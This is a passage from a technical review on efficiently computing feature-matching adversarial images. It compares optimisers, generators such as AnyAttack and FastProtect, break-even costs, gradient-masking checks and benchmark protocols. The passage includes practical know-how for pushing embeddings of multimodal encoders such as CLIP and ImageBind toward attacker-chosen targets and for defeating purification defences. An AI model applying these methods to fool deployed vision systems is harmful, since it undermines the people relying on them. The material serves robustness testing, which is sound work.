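The fraction is large when guide i is more similar to its own altered image than to those made for other guides. The temperature τ sets how heavily the loss penalizes altered images from other guides that are almost as similar, and Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.07 during training. Because the loss depends on relative similarity, it can be low even when the embeddings of a guide and its altered image differ noticeably. One of Zhang and colleagues' later fine-tuning losses compares each pair directly by cosine similarity.

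AnyAttack's generator accepts any guide but does not use the source image. It makes one perturbation per guide and adds it unchanged to any source. FastProtect, by contrast, fits the perturbation roughly to the source but does not allow a choice of guide.

Its training was also far longer. Zhang and colleagues trained for 520,000 steps on three A100s with 600 images on each, or 936 million guides in total. They paired each perturbation with five sources, so the encoder may have needed up to 4.7 billion gradient evaluations, the same number as 9.4 million separate 500-step searches. They then fine-tuned the generator for 20 epochs on each downstream dataset.

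They tested whether the attacks transferred to other models, on tasks such as finding the guide's caption from the altered image. The fairest comparison is with SU, an attack that searches separately for each image, which they adapted to match embeddings on the same CLIP encoder. Against a second CLIP encoder, SU averaged 20.9% over six retrieval measures, and AnyAttack with the cosine loss averaged 22.6%. Fine-tuning with two more networks and a retrieval loss raised AnyAttack's average to 35.9%, but SU was not given these additions. On captions written by the BLIP model, SU did better, scoring 8.7 to AnyAttack's 6.1 for similarity to the guide's caption.

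The generator therefore did only slightly worse on transfer, and sometimes did better. These tests don't measure how well it matches features on the encoder it was trained with, which matters most to a tester with white-box access, who could run PGD on the encoder directly.

### The break-even point

Preparation pays off only above a certain number of images. If training takes T seconds, a separate search takes t₁ seconds per image and the prepared method t₂, that number is

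N = T / (t₁ − t₂)

rounded up. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) uses this definition for a generator that makes synthetic images pass as real ones. Its training took less than 2.5 hours on average. If a search took one second longer per image than the generator, 2.5 hours would pay off after 9,000 images. The paper found much smaller break-even points for detectors whose gradients take a lot of computation, since t₁ is then larger while t₂ hardly changes.

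FastProtect's published times are enough to fill in the formula, with T at 43,200 seconds and t₂ at 0.04.

| Method replaced | Seconds per picture on the GPU | Break-even (pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 7 | 6,207 |
| AdvDM | 35 | 1,236 |
| Mist | 40 | 1,082 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 225 | 193 |

Counting gradient evaluations gives a similar result. The training used about 640,000 of them, as many as 100-step searches would use on 6,400 pictures. Someone who has to protect pictures on an ordinary processor saves 367 seconds per picture, so after 118 pictures the time saved exceeds the 12 hours of training on somebody else's GPU.

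The table's break-even points would be higher if the searches ran in batches. If batching cut PhotoGuard's time to 1.4 seconds per picture, FastProtect would need almost 32,000 pictures to break even. Failures raise the number too. Suppose a share q of the prepared examples misses the required distance and each of these needs an ordinary search afterwards. The formula becomes

N = T / ((1 − q) t₁ − t₂)

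With q at 0.3, the break-even point against PhotoGuard rises from 6,207 to about 8,900.

Measured in gradient evaluations, AnyAttack breaks even with 500-step searches at between 1.9 million and 9.4 million images, depending on how one counts the five sources. The break-even point measured in seconds is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report no training time and show the time per image only in a chart.

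Each of these numbers applies to only one network, layer and bound, and FastProtect's numbers also assume a fixed set of guides. Sabour and colleagues' experiment at FC7 used about 20,000 pairs, well above the break-even points in the table. But the pairs came from only 20 sources, so a perturbation prepared for one guide would have been used on only 20 images. A generator that accepts any guide would suit such an experiment better, if its matches were close enough.

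Starting a search from a prepared perturbation restores some of the fit to the individual image. When PGD started from FastProtect's output, it converged in 25 steps and protected images clearly better than FastProtect alone. PGD from the unaltered picture needed 100 steps just to match FastProtect alone. If each picture saves 75 steps, the total saving equals the computation used for training after about 8,500 pictures.

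## Checking the match and finding out why a run failed

The tester has to check that an image's features match the guide's, whether the image comes from a search, a prepared perturbation or a generator. Caffenet gave the guide's label to 95% of Sabour and colleagues' images, but that alone doesn't show that the features matched, because a label adversary can get the same label without matching the guide's features.

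*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* compares feature attacks with Carlini and Wagner's label attack on a face system that accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine similarity of their features exceeds 0.448. The researchers took pairs showing two different people and replaced one photograph with an adversarial image made to pass for the other person. With feature attacks at a delta of 5, the system accepted 4.0% of the pairs before the replacement and 92.8% after it. With the label attack, the share fell from 50.5% to 34.9%. This comparison is loose because the starting shares are too far apart for the two sets of pairs to be alike. When any wrong identity would do, feature attacks raised the share from 19.9% to 81.5%, and the label attack raised it from 8.0% to 9.3%.

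### Four tests of a match

The distance ratio is the first number to compute, but it has no natural scale. Suppose the adversary is 12 away from the guide. If the guide's nearest neighbour among ordinary photographs is 30 away, the adversary is closer than any of them. If that neighbour is 8 away, it matches the guide better than the adversary does.

Sabour and colleagues compared each adversary's remaining distance from its guide at FC7 with the average nearest-neighbour distance among training images of the guide's class, and found it much smaller. They also checked that the adversaries had moved away from their sources. At a delta of 10, only 8% were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

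The second test finds the three training images nearest to the adversary, leaving out the guide, and counts how many are also among the guide's three nearest. A related score ranks every image in a class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours. If the adversary and guide have similar ranks, they lie in similarly crowded parts of feature space. The table covers 100 random pairs per network, with a delta of 10 and at most 500 iterations.

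| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median rank difference (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | 5.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes | 91% | 100% | 1.2 |
| AlexNet trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% | 1.3 |

The medians hide some poor cases. On Caffenet, the largest rank difference was 65 percentiles.

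The third test uses the Gaussian model that Sabour and colleagues also applied to the one-step images. They fitted it to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, then compared the adversary's likelihood with that of the other five and of the 41st to 50th neighbours. The adversaries fitted the model well, whether the guide came from the training images or the validation images. But 15 points can vary in at most 14 directions, and FC7 has 4,096, so nearly all the directions in the model have to share a single variance.

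For this reason, Sabour and colleagues added a check that needs no model. With x₁ to xₖ for the reference points, z for the point under test and g for the guide's features, it averages the cosine of the angle between two directions:

Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σᵢ (xᵢ − z)·(xᵢ − g) / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

The result is 1 if z equals g, and tends to be lower for a point far from the group. The results were much like those from the likelihoods. Both measures give high scores to any point near the guide, so they partly repeat the distance ratio, but they also include a comparison with how widely natural neighbours spread.

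The last test is to compare which units are active. Sabour and colleagues measured the overlap at the first and fifth convolutional layers, as well as at the third and FC7. Feature adversaries shared 78% of active units with the source at the first layer and 33% at the fifth, while label adversaries shared 94% and 70%. The proportion of active units hardly changed in the convolutional layers, so feature adversaries must have switched some units off and others on. A tester should also compute the overlap with the guide, since a low overlap with the source could mean that the features are far from both images.

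Label adversaries gave different results in the other tests too. They have no guide, so Sabour and colleagues compared each with its own nearest neighbour. The two ranks did not correlate well, and a Gaussian around that neighbour described the label adversaries poorly.

### Finding the cause of a failed run

If the match is poor, the tester should look at the whole run and not only its final image, because each of these causes leaves a different sign.

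| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few steps | The best loss so far is still falling at the end | Continue the run |
| Steps too large | The loss jumps up and down without improving | Halve the step and keep the best image |
| Bound too tight for the layer | Most pixels are at their limits, and their gradients would push them further out | Loosen delta or match a later layer |
| Rounding to whole pixel values | The match gets worse after saving and reloading | Use steps of whole levels and judge the rounded image |
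| A layer whose distances mean little | Images close together at this layer have little in common | Change the layer or the distance measure |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several such signs into automatic checks for label attacks. To detect too few steps, they record the lowest loss so far at each step. If 1% or more of its total fall came in the last ten steps, they count the run as incomplete.

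For feature matching, this threshold can miss an unfinished run. In the two-pixel problem, gradient descent with a step of 0.01 corrects the first pixel in the first step, then closes 1% of the second pixel's remaining gap per step. After 11 steps, the last ten have contributed only 0.45% of the total fall in the loss, so the run would pass the check. But only a tenth of the second pixel's gap has closed, and the distance ratio is 0.14 when it could be 0. A better check here is to compare the loss with its value ten steps earlier. The loss has fallen by 18% over those steps, so the run has clearly not converged.

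Large steps are more harmful if the software returns the last image instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An attack could reach a working example, step past it and be recorded as a failure. A tester can guard against this by storing the image with the lowest feature distance separately, outside the library's loop. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of attack code, lists unverified implementations among the causes of biased results.

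The tester can check whether the bound caused the failure by repeating the search without it. In the two-pixel problem with delta at 0.4, the best permitted image is (0.4, 0.4), with a ratio of 0.21, and following the gradients would still raise both pixels. Without the bound, the ratio falls to zero. If the search still fails without a bound, loosening delta won't help. The bound mattered little in the face experiments, where 84.7% of pixels changed by no more than 5 levels even with delta at 10. But those searches stopped as soon as the system accepted the wrong identity, and searching for a closer match might have changed the pixels more.

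Rounding should matter mainly under tight bounds. It moves each value by up to half a level, so if the errors are uniformly distributed, their Euclidean length over Caffenet's 154,587 inputs is about 114 levels. A perturbation that changes every value by 10 has a length of about 3,930, so the rounding error is about 3% of the perturbation, rising to 29% if every value changes by only 1. The effect on the features may be smaller, because the rounding errors aren't chosen to move the features in a particular direction.

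Compressing the file is far worse. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) tested images altered to match a target text in an embedding space. JPEG compression cut the average cosine similarity to the target from 0.72 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 average for unaltered images. A tester should therefore save adversaries in a lossless format and compute the distance ratio from the reloaded file.

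### Small images and a network fine-tuned for style

Sabour and colleagues' failures show how hard it can be to identify a single cause. One failure involved small images from MNIST and CIFAR10, some of which needed a bound so loose that the guide image became visible in the result. The features of such an image should resemble the guide's, so a low distance ratio is not surprising.

A likely cause is the small number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 values, about 1/200 as many as Caffenet's input, so far fewer small changes can add up. Sabour and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that network depth, receptive field size or the kind of image might be responsible, but the small-image experiments changed all three at once.

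The other failure was at FC7 of the Caffenet fine-tuned for photographic style. Sabour and colleagues' suspicion about Euclidean distance there could explain why a tester would learn little from a close match. It doesn't fully explain why the search stopped, because an optimiser can lower a distance even if the distance isn't meaningful. Inactive units or a badly scaled loss could also have stopped it. Searches on the class scores may have worked simply because there were fewer numbers to match.

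Two measurements would help separate these explanations. The first compares the average distance between images of the same style with the average distance between images of different styles. If the two averages are about equal, distances at that layer carry little information about style. The second is a search without the pixel bound. If that search also stops early, the problem lies in the optimisation.

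### Defences that obstruct the optimiser

Sometimes a search fails because the network's gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient masking can make an attack fail without reducing the number of adversarial examples. The network then looks more robust than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can obscure its gradients. It may contain an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness so that each gradient differs from the last, or run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on these effects. Their attacks overcame six of the seven completely and one partially.

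They also list five warning signs:

1. One large step works better than many small ones.
2. Examples computed without the network's gradients work better than those computed with them.
3. A search with no bound doesn't always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds examples that the search missed.
5. Loosening the bound doesn't raise the success rate.

The list was written for label attacks, and some of its signs are less useful for feature matching. A single step or random noise will almost never match the 4,096 features of FC7, even on an undefended network, so the absence of the first and fourth signs doesn't rule out a problem. The third sign is more useful because, if the target comes from a real guide image, an unbounded search has at least one perfect solution, the guide itself.

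Researchers have often treated passing all five checks as proof that a defense does not use gradient masking. In a typical case, the appendix of *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy under attack falls from 44.83% at a bound of 8/255 to 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255 and 8.12% at 64/255. The method also passes the other four checks, and the paper concludes that the method does not use gradient masking.

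Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample to the checklist in a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network. The defence's original evaluation had shown none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. At a bound of 4/255, ten-step PGD left a ResNet-50 with 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the defence fell to 44.5%, lower than without it. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the averaged attack used 25 times as many gradient evaluations, but it did remove the defence's apparent gain of about ten points.

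*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it. This seems right for feature matching, where a defence may slow the search, limit how close it gets, or both. Pintor and colleagues offer a simple measurement to make before the search. They compute the loss at 100 random points very close to the image and flag the model if the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average.

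*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the attack itself. The network is modified slightly so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the bound, and the attack is then run on it. If the attack fails on the modified network, it is too weak for its failure on the original network to be evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

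### An autoencoder in front of the encoder

The study by Akbarian and colleagues raises this question for feature matching. They use ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and other kinds of data in one space. The attack uses PGD to raise the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of a chosen text. Their defence first passes the image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it with some randomness. It does this ten times and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

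The autoencoder cut the average similarity to the target from 0.72 to 0.12 on images that had been altered without the defence in place. Plain JPEG compression also cut it to 0.12. When an image generator redrew the altered pictures from their embeddings, a classifier recognised the attacker's target in 62% of the results without the defence and in none with it. These tests give little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

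A separate experiment tested how many steps the attack needed when the autoencoder was included in its optimisation. Each run was limited to 3,000 steps and succeeded if its similarity reached 0.8. Runs without the autoencoder generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. No run with the autoencoder reached that threshold, and most were still below 0.19 after 3,000 steps.

Akbarian and colleagues interpret this as meaning that the attack requires much more computation. But they recorded failed runs as taking 3,000 steps, so we don't know how many steps those runs would need. It could be 4,000 or 400,000, or no number might be enough. The similarity threshold of 0.8 is also strict, since the classifier first recognised the target at an average similarity of 0.52 in undefended runs. But runs that end at 0.19 would still fail with a threshold of 0.52, so the strict threshold doesn't explain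 why this search failed.

They offer two reasons for it. One is that the autoencoder "disrupts the gradient flow", in which case close matches may exist that PGD can't find. The other is that it restricts changes to natural-looking images. The encoder may then never receive the fine noise that the attack depends on, and the defence would provide real robustness. The main text reports none of the five standard checks for masking. At one point it also says that the attacker in this setting cannot optimise through the autoencoder, although the step-count experiment does so.

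The paper also doesn't show how similar an ordinary photograph of the target is to the target text, which is an important baseline. It gives an unaltered image a similarity of 1 to its own label, which suggests that it compared the image with its own clean embedding rather than with text. If the baseline were 0.3, for example, ordinary photographs wouldn't reach 0.8, and 0.19 would be much closer to a meaningful match than it looks.

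Running the search without a pixel bound can help show whether a run failed because the search was weak or because the system is robust. The tester first passes a real photograph of the target through the autoencoder and the encoder and records its similarity to the text as a baseline. The tester then runs the unbounded search from the source image through the same system. The search is now allowed to produce the photograph itself, so if it ends well below the baseline, it has missed a better answer. This would point to blocked gradients or a poorly tuned search. If the unbounded search succeeds and the similarity falls steadily as the bound tightens, real robustness becomes more plausible.

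A second test, inspired by Zimmermann and colleagues, can check the search within the bound. The tester adds a known perturbation within the bound to the source and records the features that the whole system produces. These features become the target for a new search from the unaltered source. The known perturbation matches the target perfectly, so the distance ratio should approach zero. The autoencoder's random draw has to stay fixed, or the target would change from step to step. Running the same test without the autoencoder shows how close the search normally gets.

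Fixing the randomness also makes it possible to plot the loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted it for another defence. The loss surface was full of spikes with the randomness on and much smoother with it off, but the smoother surface still had a significant local minimum, so randomness was only part of the obstacle.

If the search failed to reach the planted target, that would be strong evidence that the original result reflects the optimiser. Success would be weaker evidence of robustness, because a planted target may lie close to the source in feature space and be much easier to reach than a distant text. Until someone runs such tests, the experiment shows only that this PGD search fails within 3,000 steps. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined relied on obstructed gradients, so a tester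 should not assume that the autoencoder has removed the close matches.

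## Comparing the methods on equal terms

By default, CleverHans stops after 10 signed steps, however poor the match is. Sabour and colleagues allowed L-BFGS-B up to 500 iterations, a limit that some runs may never have reached. These numbers don't show which method needs less computation, because L-BFGS-B might have been closer to the guide after 10 iterations than the signed steps were. A fair comparison would measure how much computation each method needs to reach the same distance ratio on the same problem.

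### How unequal settings change the ranking

Ozbulak and colleagues ran label attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted the iterations until the network gave the target label. When every attack multiplied its gradient by the same constant, signed steps needed 80 iterations on average and plain gradient steps needed 114. When every step changed the pixels by the same total amount, signed steps needed 116 and plain gradient steps needed 55.

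Signed steps did better in the first test largely because they were bigger. The second test isn't neutral either, because a plain gradient step concentrates its change on the most sensitive pixels. The plain step's lead could shrink or disappear under a limit on the largest change to any pixel, such as delta. Ozbulak and colleagues use "L-BFGS" to mean the plain gradient steps, not the optimiser of that name.

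Running times can mislead in the same way. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports times for label attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with one GPU. DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear at each step, finished in under a minute but was the weakest attack. A long PGD run took about 18 hours, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took 55 hours. But each PGD run covers only one perturbation bound, while Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change and so covers every bound. Testing four bounds would take about 72 hours with PGD, longer than with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

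Some papers claim a saving in computation but don't measure it. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) argues that the fast gradient sign method is more efficient than L-BFGS because it needs one gradient instead of several. Each attempt does take less computation, but the argument leaves out how often one gradient is enough. The paper also wrongly describes L-BFGS as a search that tries random perturbations.

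### A protocol for feature matching

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of label attacks, already avoids most of these problems. It compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It wraps each network in code that counts forward and backward passes, stops the attack after 2,000 passes in total, and keeps the best example found. An attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step can therefore make 1,000 gradient evaluations. The benchmark then scores each attack against the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image.

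A similar protocol would work for feature matching:

1. Fix the network, layer, distance measure, source-guide pairs and delta. Every method then starts at the same distance from each guide, so the distance ratios are directly comparable.
2. Give every method the same number of gradient evaluations, and count line-search trials, restarts, stopping tests and Jacobian products.
3. After each evaluation, record the lowest distance ratio so far, using the image rounded to whole pixel values. This check is part of the test, so it doesn't count towards the method's cost.
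4. Measure the time in seconds on a named processor, once with single pairs and once with full batches.
5. Tune every method on separate pairs with the same number of trial settings, and add the cost of tuning and training to the total.

This gives a curve of distance ratio against the number of evaluations for each method. The average height of the curve is a convenient summary, but it favors methods that improve early. Suppose each method gets 100 evaluations. One falls from 1 to 0.2 after 10 evaluations and stays there, so its average is 0.28. Another stays at 1 for 50 evaluations and then falls to 0.1, so its average is 0.55. The second method has the worse average but the better final match, so a comparison should report both the average and the final ratio.

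One run may not be enough to draw the curve. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that iterated signed steps often use a step size equal to the bound divided by the planned number of steps. A 100-step run stopped after 10 steps has covered at most a tenth of the bound, whereas a planned 10-step run could have covered all of it. The tester therefore has to run such a method separately for each budget.

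Tuning adds less computation per pair when the test has more pairs. Trying five settings on 20 pairs, with 500 steps per search, takes 50,000 gradient evaluations. In a test with 100 pairs, this adds 500 evaluations per pair, which doubles the computation for a 500-step search. In a test with 10,000 pairs, it adds only five per pair.

Using default settings avoids the tuning but can be just as unfair. AttackBench tested APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, under a limit on the total pixel change, the original code scored 90.9% of the best possible result, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the toolbox's use of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

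### Comparing parts instead of whole methods

Even with equal budgets, two named methods usually differ in several ways at once. LOTS and the CleverHans loop, for instance, differ in how they scale the gradient, but also in their bound, rounding and stopping rule. If one did better, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by splitting label attacks into interchangeable parts. One group of parts, the surface, turns the network's derivatives into a direction for the next step. It consists of a loss function, an optional rule for weighting the input features (a saliency map), and a way of scaling the result. The other group, the traveler, moves the input. It consists of an optional random start, an optional change of variables that keeps inputs in range, and an optimiser. Four loss functions,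 three saliency maps, three ways of scaling, two choices each for the random start and the change of variables, and four optimisers give 576 combinations, of which only eight were known attacks.

Their measure of cost includes computing time:

B = size of the change + θ × computing time

The weight θ is 0 if time doesn't matter and larger if it does. The Pareto Ensemble Attack is the curve of the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget B. No single attack was best at every budget. An attack is better the smaller the area between its own curve and that of the Pareto Ensemble Attack.

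Adding time to quality in one number makes the ranking depend on θ and on the hardware, a drawback that a two-dimensional curve avoids. Suppose one feature search reaches a ratio of 0.1 in 2 seconds and a second reaches 0.3 in half a second. With θ at 0.2 per second, the totals are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second search ranks higher. On a processor twice as fast, the totals are 0.3 and 0.35, so the first ranks higher.

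Sheatsley and colleagues tested their combinations on seven datasets, three of which contained images. Changes of variables lost all 86 statistically significant comparisons that involved them. This is a reason for a tester using Adam to clip the pixels instead of optimising through a tanh function. Random starts won 51 of 83 comparisons. Adam won about half of the 503 significant comparisons between optimisers, and plain gradient descent won a third. In AttackBench, by contrast, the best attacks seldom used Adam or momentum, though nearly all of them normalised the gradient and none of the top-ranked ones kept a fixed step size. The two studies used different networks and data, and neither tested feature matching, where overshooting does more harm.

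The rankings also depended on the network. On handwritten digits, when the change was measured by its Euclidean length and time was ignored, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. A tester who works with both kinds of encoder should therefore repeat the comparison on each. Counting time had less effect under a limit on the largest pixel change, where it hardly altered the rankings.

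### Measured times of optimisers

The clearest published timings are for label attacks. Tao and colleagues ran several update rules on a ResNet-34, each for 10 steps with batches of 50 images on one Nvidia A30. Iterated signed steps took 20.7 seconds, PGD took 21.3, and AdaGrad, which divides each pixel's gradient by a measure of its past size, took 23.5. Adam does similar arithmetic for each pixel, so it should also take only about 10% longer than signed steps. AdaGrad's peak memory use was 3% higher than PGD's.

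NCS, an attack that does more work per step, took 288.4 seconds, 13 times as long as PGD, and used 72% more memory. On ResNet-34, the network used to compute the adversarial images, NCS succeeded on all the images and PGD on 98.7%. When Tao and colleagues transferred the images to another network, Inception-v3, NCS succeeded on 62.8% and PGD on 20.5%. The extra computation would gain a tester almost nothing on a single known network, but might be acceptable to someone who needs the images to transfer.

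Tao and colleagues used 1,000 test images but don't say whether the times cover all of them. If the times do, PGD needed about 2.1 milliseconds per gradient evaluation.

Running time can differ much more between libraries than between update rules. On CIFAR-10 with a V100 GPU, AttackBench reports 692 seconds for iterated signed steps in the Foolbox library and 282 seconds for PGD in AdvLib. The two methods differ only in PGD's random start, and they used almost the same number of passes. A comparison in seconds should therefore run all the methods in one code base, because otherwise it may rank the implementations instead of the methods.

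A single signed step was much faster in the same benchmark. It took 7.9 seconds, including a search for the smallest bound at which it worked, but scored 62.9% of the best possible result, compared with 94.6% for the Foolbox attack.

### All the methods in one table

Where the computation required depends on the layer, the table gives it for Caffenet's FC7 layer. In the last column, "measured" means someone compared the method with another by timing it or counting its operations. "Claimed" means its developers called it efficient without such a test, and "inferred" means the saving is deduced only from arithmetic or the method's structure.

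| Method | Gradient evaluations per step | Typical steps | Extra memory | Batching | Possible target | Evidence for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS-B | 1 to 2 | up to 500 | 31 MB per image | hard in the usual software | any vector | baseline |
| Single signed step | 1 | 1 | almost none | easy | any vector | inferred; poor match |
| Repeated signed steps | 1 | 10 to 100 in published code | almost none | easy | any vector | claimed |
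| Adam | 1 | 100 in published code | 1.2 MB per image | easy | any vector | inferred |
| LOTS | 1, or 1.5 with a stopping test | up to 500 | 0.6 MB per image | easy | any vector | claimed |
| Gauss-Newton, whole Jacobian | about 2,000 | unknown | 2.5 GB per image | hard | any vector | inferred; probably no saving at FC7 |
| Gauss-Newton, products only | 1 per inner iteration | unknown | a few vectors | possible | any vector | inferred |
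| JMA | half per output, plus the forward pass | 12 to 58 | small if there are few outputs | hard | region of class scores | measured: 3 to 10 times faster than LOTS, on class scores |
| Trust region | 1 or more | 3 to 10 in one test | almost none | possible | label | measured: about 27 times faster than Carlini and Wagner on ResNet-50 |
| Krylov subspace | 65 to 1,324 | under 4 | one vector per product | possible | label | measured: fewer steps, but no saving in time |
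| Activation reuse | 0.5 to 1 | as for PGD | one output per layer | possible | label so far | measured: about half the operations |
| Bullseye Polytope | 1 per picture and network | 800 in one test | almost none | easy | features of one picture | measured: 11 to 86 times faster than Convex Polytope |
| FastProtect | none after training | none | a few shared perturbations | easy | fixed guides | measured: 0.04 seconds instead of 7 |
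| AnyAttack | none after training | one generator pass | generator's weights | easy | any guide image | inferred |

FastProtect and AnyAttack need training first, so their savings depend on the number of images.

The factors in the last column have different baselines, so multiplying or ranking them makes no sense. Only FastProtect and Bullseye Polytope have a measured saving on a feature-matching objective, and neither comparison included L-BFGS. Repeated signed steps and LOTS, the most direct replacements for L-BFGS, have the weakest evidence in the table.

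### The two-pixel results together

The two-pixel problem allows an exact comparison. The network computes (10·x₁, x₂), the target is (5, 0.8), and the search starts at (0, 0).

| Method | Distance ratio after 5 evaluations | Evaluations to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 0 | about 1.5 |
| L-BFGS | 0 | 5 |
| Signed steps of 0.1 | 0.06 | 8 |
| LOTS, steps of 0.1 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.1 | 0.08 | more than 10 |
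| Gradient descent, step 0.0198 | 0.90 | 231 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.01 | 0.15 | 275 |
| Single signed step of 1 | 0.99 | never |

The two gradient descent rows show why a curve is better than a single number. The smaller step has a much lower ratio after five evaluations, but the larger step reaches 0.01 first. Adam's ratio also rises again to about 0.4 after ten evaluations.

Changing one number in the problem changes the ranking. With a target of (4.5, 0.8), signed steps and LOTS never get below a ratio of 0.11 unless the tester shrinks the step, while L-BFGS still finds the exact answer in five evaluations.

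L-BFGS and Gauss-Newton look better in this example than they might on a photograph. With only two pixels and two features, L-BFGS captures all the curvature in two iterations, and the Jacobian takes almost no computation. Each pixel affects only one feature, there are no rectifiers to switch on or off, and the bound never takes effect. The example also leaves out batching, memory and processor speed, which may matter more than the number of steps.

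### The missing test of L-BFGS

None of the work discussed so far compares L-BFGS-B with repeated signed steps, Adam or LOTS on the same feature objective. Sabour and colleagues compared L-BFGS-B only with a single signed step, and Rozsa and colleagues ran only LOTS.

The experiment would be small. It could use Caffenet at FC7 and Conv2, with delta at 5 and 10 and 200 source-guide pairs, which would make the results comparable with the original ones. Six methods would run for 1,000 gradient evaluations on each pair:

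- L-BFGS-B from SciPy
- a batched L-BFGS-B that keeps a separate history for each pair
- signed steps of a fixed size
- signed steps that halve when the loss stops falling
- Adam with clipping
- LOTS with the same bound, scaled by the largest gradient among the pixels that can still move

This takes 4.8 million gradient evaluations. Trying five settings per method on 20 other pairs adds 2.4 million. At the 10 milliseconds per evaluation assumed earlier, the whole experiment would take about 20 hours on one machine, and less with batching.

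The results should include the median ratio and the ratio for the worst tenth of the pairs, since a method that is usually quick may fail badly on a few. Adding some planted targets, like those suggested for the autoencoder defence, would also help, since any distance remaining on them is due to the optimiser.

The SciPy and batched versions of L-BFGS-B should need similar numbers of evaluations, so the difference between their times would show how much time the usual software adds. If the batched version reached a ratio of 0.12 in fewer evaluations than signed steps and in no more time, L-BFGS's reputation for slowness would be mostly due to its implementation. If it needed as many evaluations as signed steps, estimating curvature would help little on this objective, and the simpler methods would be the better choice even if they were no easier to batch.

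### Choosing a method by purpose

For a single precise example, the computing time of L-BFGS hardly matters, because 500 to 1,000 evaluations would take 5 to 10 seconds at the assumed speed. Batching is irrelevant. L-BFGS-B is a reasonable first choice because it adjusts its own step length and stays within the bound. The tester can then run signed steps or Adam with a small step size from its result and keep the image closest to the target in feature space. If keeping the change hard to see matters more than a small further reduction in feature distance, LOTS with an early stop is worth trying.

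With thousands of test pairs, batching matters most, which favours Adam or signed steps that shrink over time. A first pass of 100 steps on 20,000 pairs takes 2 million gradient evaluations. If Tao and colleagues' times cover 1,000 images, this would take about 70 minutes for a ResNet-34 on their GPU. Pairs that are still improving can go into a longer second pass. Running L-BFGS-B on perhaps 100 of the pairs would show whether the quick method stops short of the best available match. A prepared perturbation makes sense only if many sources share one guide and the number of images exceeds the break-even point.

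Adversarial training needs new examples for a network that keeps changing, so a generator or shared perturbation trained in advance would soon be out of date. Methods such as FARE also have no guide to match. A few signed gradient steps from a random start are the practical choice, and published training runs use between 2 and 10. Reusing activations might halve the operations, but it first needs to be tested on features.

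Live use, such as a website that protects each picture as an artist uploads it, leaves little time for a search. FastProtect is fast enough if a fixed set of guides is acceptable and the network stays the same. If users choose the guide, a generator like AnyAttack's is the closest option, though the tester would need to check its distance ratios first. If a few seconds are available, a short PGD search starting from the prepared perturbation can improve the match.
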